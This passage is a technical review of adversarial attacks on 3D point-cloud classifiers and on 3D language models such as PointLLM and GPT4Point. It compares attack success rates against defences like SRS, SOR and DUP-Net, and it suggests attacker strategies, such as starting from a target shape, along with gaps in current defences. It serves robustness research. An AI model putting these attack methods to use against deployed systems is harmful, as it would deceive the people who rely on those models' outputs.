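Adversarial training also works on point clouds, but Sun and colleagues found only modest gains. Their adversarially trained PointNet reached just 16.1% accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack that could shift each coordinate by 0.05. They traced much of the problem to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature across all the points. During training, the gradient for that feature therefore reaches only one of roughly a thousand points. Replacing max pooling with a trainable layer that sorts and combines the values raised accuracy to 33.6%, and training against stronger attacks raised it to 47.0%.

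The protection from adversarial training also depends on the kind of change used in training. In *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance*, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025) computed attacks on PointNet and used them on other, defended classifiers. At the smaller of two budgets, their best attack succeeded in 79.2% of cases against SRS, 62.9% against SOR and 22.6% against adversarial training. Against HiT-ADV the ranking was reversed, and adversarial training protected least. Lou and colleagues trained PointNet and DGCNN on attacks that move points individually, but HiT-ADV still succeeded in 99.76% of cases against PointNet and 100% against DGCNN.

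### Attacks on PointLLM and GPT4Point

GPT4Point and PointLLM both use the Point-BERT encoder, but GPT4Point connects it through a small transformer to a different language model, OPT. Liu and Cheung tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT4Point and the 7-billion-parameter version of PointLLM.

The researchers ran feature attacks, which they call vision attacks, and output attacks, which they call caption attacks. The feature attacks use cosine similarity between feature vectors after the projector, so they target the vectors the decoder receives. Both types of attack use HiT-ADV's region selection, smoothing and distortion penalties.

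In the main test, the models named objects from ModelNet40 and Objaverse, a more varied collection with written descriptions. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4 judged whether the answer and the reference named the same category. The attacker targeted only objects that the model had named correctly. Each attack ran for ten rounds of 100 steps, and the penalty on distortion rose after a success and fell after a failure.

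Without a defence, untargeted feature attacks succeeded on 85.4% of ModelNet40 objects for PointLLM and 92.9% for GPT4Point. On Objaverse, the rates were 91.4% and 93.7%. Output attacks succeeded almost as often on ModelNet40 but less often on Objaverse, where the rates were 69.7% for PointLLM and 78.2% for GPT4Point.

The attacks also worsened full descriptions. GPT-4 scored each caption from 0 to 100 by how many details, such as colour, material and shape, matched a human description. The feature attack lowered PointLLM's average from 46.6 to 26.4 and GPT4Point's from 48.4 to 9.9. GPT4Point's score fell further even though its objects were less distorted, so it appears to be more fragile. The two models have different decoders and different connections to the encoder, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

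### Why targeted attacks mostly failed

Targeted attacks on the 3D models succeeded in only 12.1% to 20.8% of cases, depending on the model, dataset and type of attack. To succeed, the attacker had to make the model name a chosen category. Attacks on undefended LLaVA at 4/255 produced an exact chosen sentence every time, which sounds harder. Targeted 3D attacks also distorted the objects much more than untargeted ones. For feature attacks on PointLLM with ModelNet40, the Hausdorff distance was 0.22 with a target and 0.06 without one.

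Liu and Cheung's explanation is that the encoder maps shapes to features irregularly, so small movements of the points don't lead steadily towards another object's features. To test this, they removed all limits on distortion and ran the targeted output attack twice, once on the points and once directly on the encoder's feature vectors.

| Model | Points changed, ModelNet40 | Features changed, ModelNet40 | Points changed, Objaverse | Features changed, Objaverse |
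|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM | 16.0% | 48.9% | 20.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT4Point | 20.2% | 67.6% | 23.9% | 84.5% |

The attacker can often steer the decoder with suitable features, so the decoder is not the main obstacle. But an attacker who edits the features directly can also use vectors that no point cloud would produce, which makes the attack easier whether or not the encoder is irregular.

With no limit on distortion, an attacker could rearrange a chair's points into an exact copy of a real table, and the model would call it a table as often as it normally recognises tables. The low success rates for changed points, such as 16.0%, therefore mean that the search failed to find changes that certainly exist. An irregular encoder could well cause such failures, because its gradients would be a poor guide, but that irregularity gives little security against an attacker who searches differently.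 For example, the attacker could start from the table and move its points towards the chair for as long as the model still answers "table".

Smoothing also made the attacks less successful. In another test of the output attack on PointLLM, the targeted success rate on ModelNet40 was 15.6% when the attacker only chose the regions and 8.2% when the attacker also smoothed the changes. Smoothing forces neighbouring points to move together, even when their gradients point in different directions.

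### The three defences on language models

Liu and Cheung then applied SRS, SOR and DUP-Net to the attacked objects. The table gives attack success rates on ModelNet40, so lower numbers mean better protection.

| Model and attack | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, untargeted feature | 85.4% | 82.8% | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| PointLLM, untargeted output | 82.6% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.4% |
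| PointLLM, targeted feature | 14.1% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| PointLLM, targeted output | 12.1% | 12.0% | 11.1% | 10.2% |
| GPT4Point, untargeted feature | 92.9% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT4Point, untargeted output | 91.7% | 88.3% | 90.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT4Point, targeted feature | 17.9% | 17.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| GPT4Point, targeted output | 17.1% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 14.3% |

DUP-Net lowered the attack success rate the most in every row, but never by more than 11.2 points. SOR made almost no difference to untargeted attacks. On Objaverse, where Liu and Cheung tested only SRS and SOR, the largest drop came from SRS, which cut the untargeted output attack's success rate on PointLLM from 69.7% to 60.5%.

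These attacks were not adapted to the defences, so this was the easiest kind of test for the defences to pass. In the same kind of test on images, purifiers restored most of LLaVA's caption quality. An attacker who adapted to SOR or DUP-Net would presumably do at least as well, so the three defences give these models little protection against this attack.

However, the defences themselves may cause some of the errors. Deleting points can make a model misname an unattacked object, and the untargeted success rate counts any wrong category as a success. Liu and Cheung don't report accuracy on clean objects with the defences in place. Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, measured this for a classifier that matches point clouds to text as CLIP matches images to text. On clean ModelNet40 objects, accuracy fell from 70.99% to 55.75%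 with SRS, 65.56% with SOR and 61.67% with DUP-Net. If SRS did similar harm to PointLLM, the measured success rate would stay near 20% even if SRS removed the attack completely. Such harm can't account for a rate of 82.8%, but it may hide a small benefit from the defence.

### Would a classifier have done any better?

Liu and Cheung conclude that existing 3D defences offer limited protection for 3D language models and call for defences designed for these models. That recommendation makes sense if existing defences protect classifiers but fail when the output is text. The study didn't test them on a classifier under the same attack, so it can't show whether this is true.

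The closest substitute is Lou and colleagues' test of HiT-ADV, which also computed the attack without accounting for the three defences. The next table compares that test with the untargeted feature attacks on language models, and includes GeoA3, an older attack that moves points individually while trying to preserve the local surface. All figures are attack success rates on ModelNet40.

| Model and attack | No defence | SRS | SOR | DUP-Net |
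|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, GeoA3 | 100% | 40.66% | 18.76% | 13.65% |
| PointNet, HiT-ADV | 100% | 84.95% | 87.86% | 72.27% |
| DGCNN, HiT-ADV | 100% | 66.82% | 83.98% | 92.37% |
| PointLLM, feature attack | 85.4% | 82.8% | 84.9% | 80.5% |
| GPT4Point, feature attack | 92.9% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 83.5% |

On PointNet, SOR stops about four-fifths of the GeoA3 attacks but only an eighth of the HiT-ADV attacks. Judging by these figures, the defences fail on language models largely because the attack bends the surface smoothly, and they would also fail on a classifier.

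The defences seem somewhat weaker on the language models than on the classifiers. With SRS, the attack success rate on PointLLM is 97% of the rate without it, compared with 85% for PointNet and 67% for DGCNN. The size of the clouds may explain the difference. If SRS deletes 500 points, it removes about half of a 1,024-point cloud but only 6% of an 8,192-point one, and the denser cloud still shows the attacker's shape clearly. Differences in the encoders and attack losses could also contribute.

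In tests of HiT-ADV, Li and colleagues found much better protection on the same two classifiers, which complicates the comparison. They report accuracy on ModelNet40, so higher is better.

| Defence against HiT-ADV | PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.33% | 1.29% |
| SOR | 59.61% | 64.63% |
| Ada3Diff | 63.24% | 65.07% |
| PWAVEP | 66.49% | 77.02% |

Lou and colleagues' attack fooled PointNet in 87.86% of cases when SOR was used as a defence, which leaves at most about 12% correct, whereas Li and colleagues measured 59.61%. The two groups may have used different SOR thresholds or allowed different amounts of distortion. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) found that such differences are common and make fair comparison difficult.

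The disagreement matters for Liu and Cheung's conclusion. If SOR usually lets a classifier recognise most objects altered by HiT-ADV, its failure on PointLLM is evidence that the defence doesn't transfer. If Lou and colleagues' figures are more typical, SOR gives classifiers little protection either, and its failure on PointLLM is weaker evidence of a transfer problem.

The missing control would take fairly little work. Researchers could train a simple classifier on Point-BERT's features, attack it with the same smoothing, distortion penalties and number of points, and apply the three defences with the same settings. They could also attack PointLLM by moving points individually, without the smoothing. If SOR stopped that attack on the classifier but not on PointLLM, the language model would be the likely cause.

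Even with a control, naming objects would be a limited test of generated text. Deleting points could remove a thin handle or the legs of a small figure without changing the object's category. Liu and Cheung didn't test the defences on full captions, so there is no evidence on whether the model can still describe an object's details correctly from a filtered cloud.

### Purification and adversarial training remain untested

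As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a diffusion purifier or an adversarially trained encoder in PointLLM or GPT4Point. Later work has extended the attacks instead. In *Infinite Babble*, Sun, Hong and colleagues (2026) distort the geometry of objects to make 3D language models use more computation, as verbose images do to image models.

The results on classifiers give little reason to expect diffusion purification to work against smooth deformations. Against another attack, Eidos, DGCNN's accuracy was 86.76% with Ada3Diff, compared with 66.43% with SOR, but against HiT-ADV, Ada3Diff was less than half a percentage point better than SOR. Li and colleagues reimplemented Ada3Diff because the original code wasn't available, so the original might do better. A purifier may also treat a smooth bump as part of the object's natural shape, and adding enough noise to remove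 the bump could erase real details.

PointLLM takes a colour for each point, but Li and colleagues describe purification only for positions. A purifier that moves points or adds new ones would have to give them suitable colours, or the model might describe the shape correctly but get the colours wrong. PWAVEP would also need a different loss, because PointLLM doesn't output one label from a fixed list. The defender could use the model's first answer as the reference text, but would then have to compute gradients through the language decoder for every object.

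Adversarial training has more evidence in its favour for encoders that match 3D shapes to text. In Gu and colleagues' tests, it raised average accuracy on ModelNet40 under eight attacks from 21.10% to 65.89%. Part of this gain probably comes from training on the dataset itself, because accuracy on clean objects also rose, from 70.99% to 89.95%. Luo, Qu and Gao also study how to use CLIP to make point-cloud recognition robust without training on each new set of categories (*Learning Robust 3D Representation from CLIP via Dual Denoising*).

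An encoder like theirs could replace Point-BERT in PointLLM if its features stayed close to Point-BERT's. FARE's loss could be adapted to keep them close, with Point-BERT's features for the clean object as the target. The training attacks would have to include smooth deformations, since training on individually moved points left PointNet and DGCNN almost defenceless against HiT-ADV.
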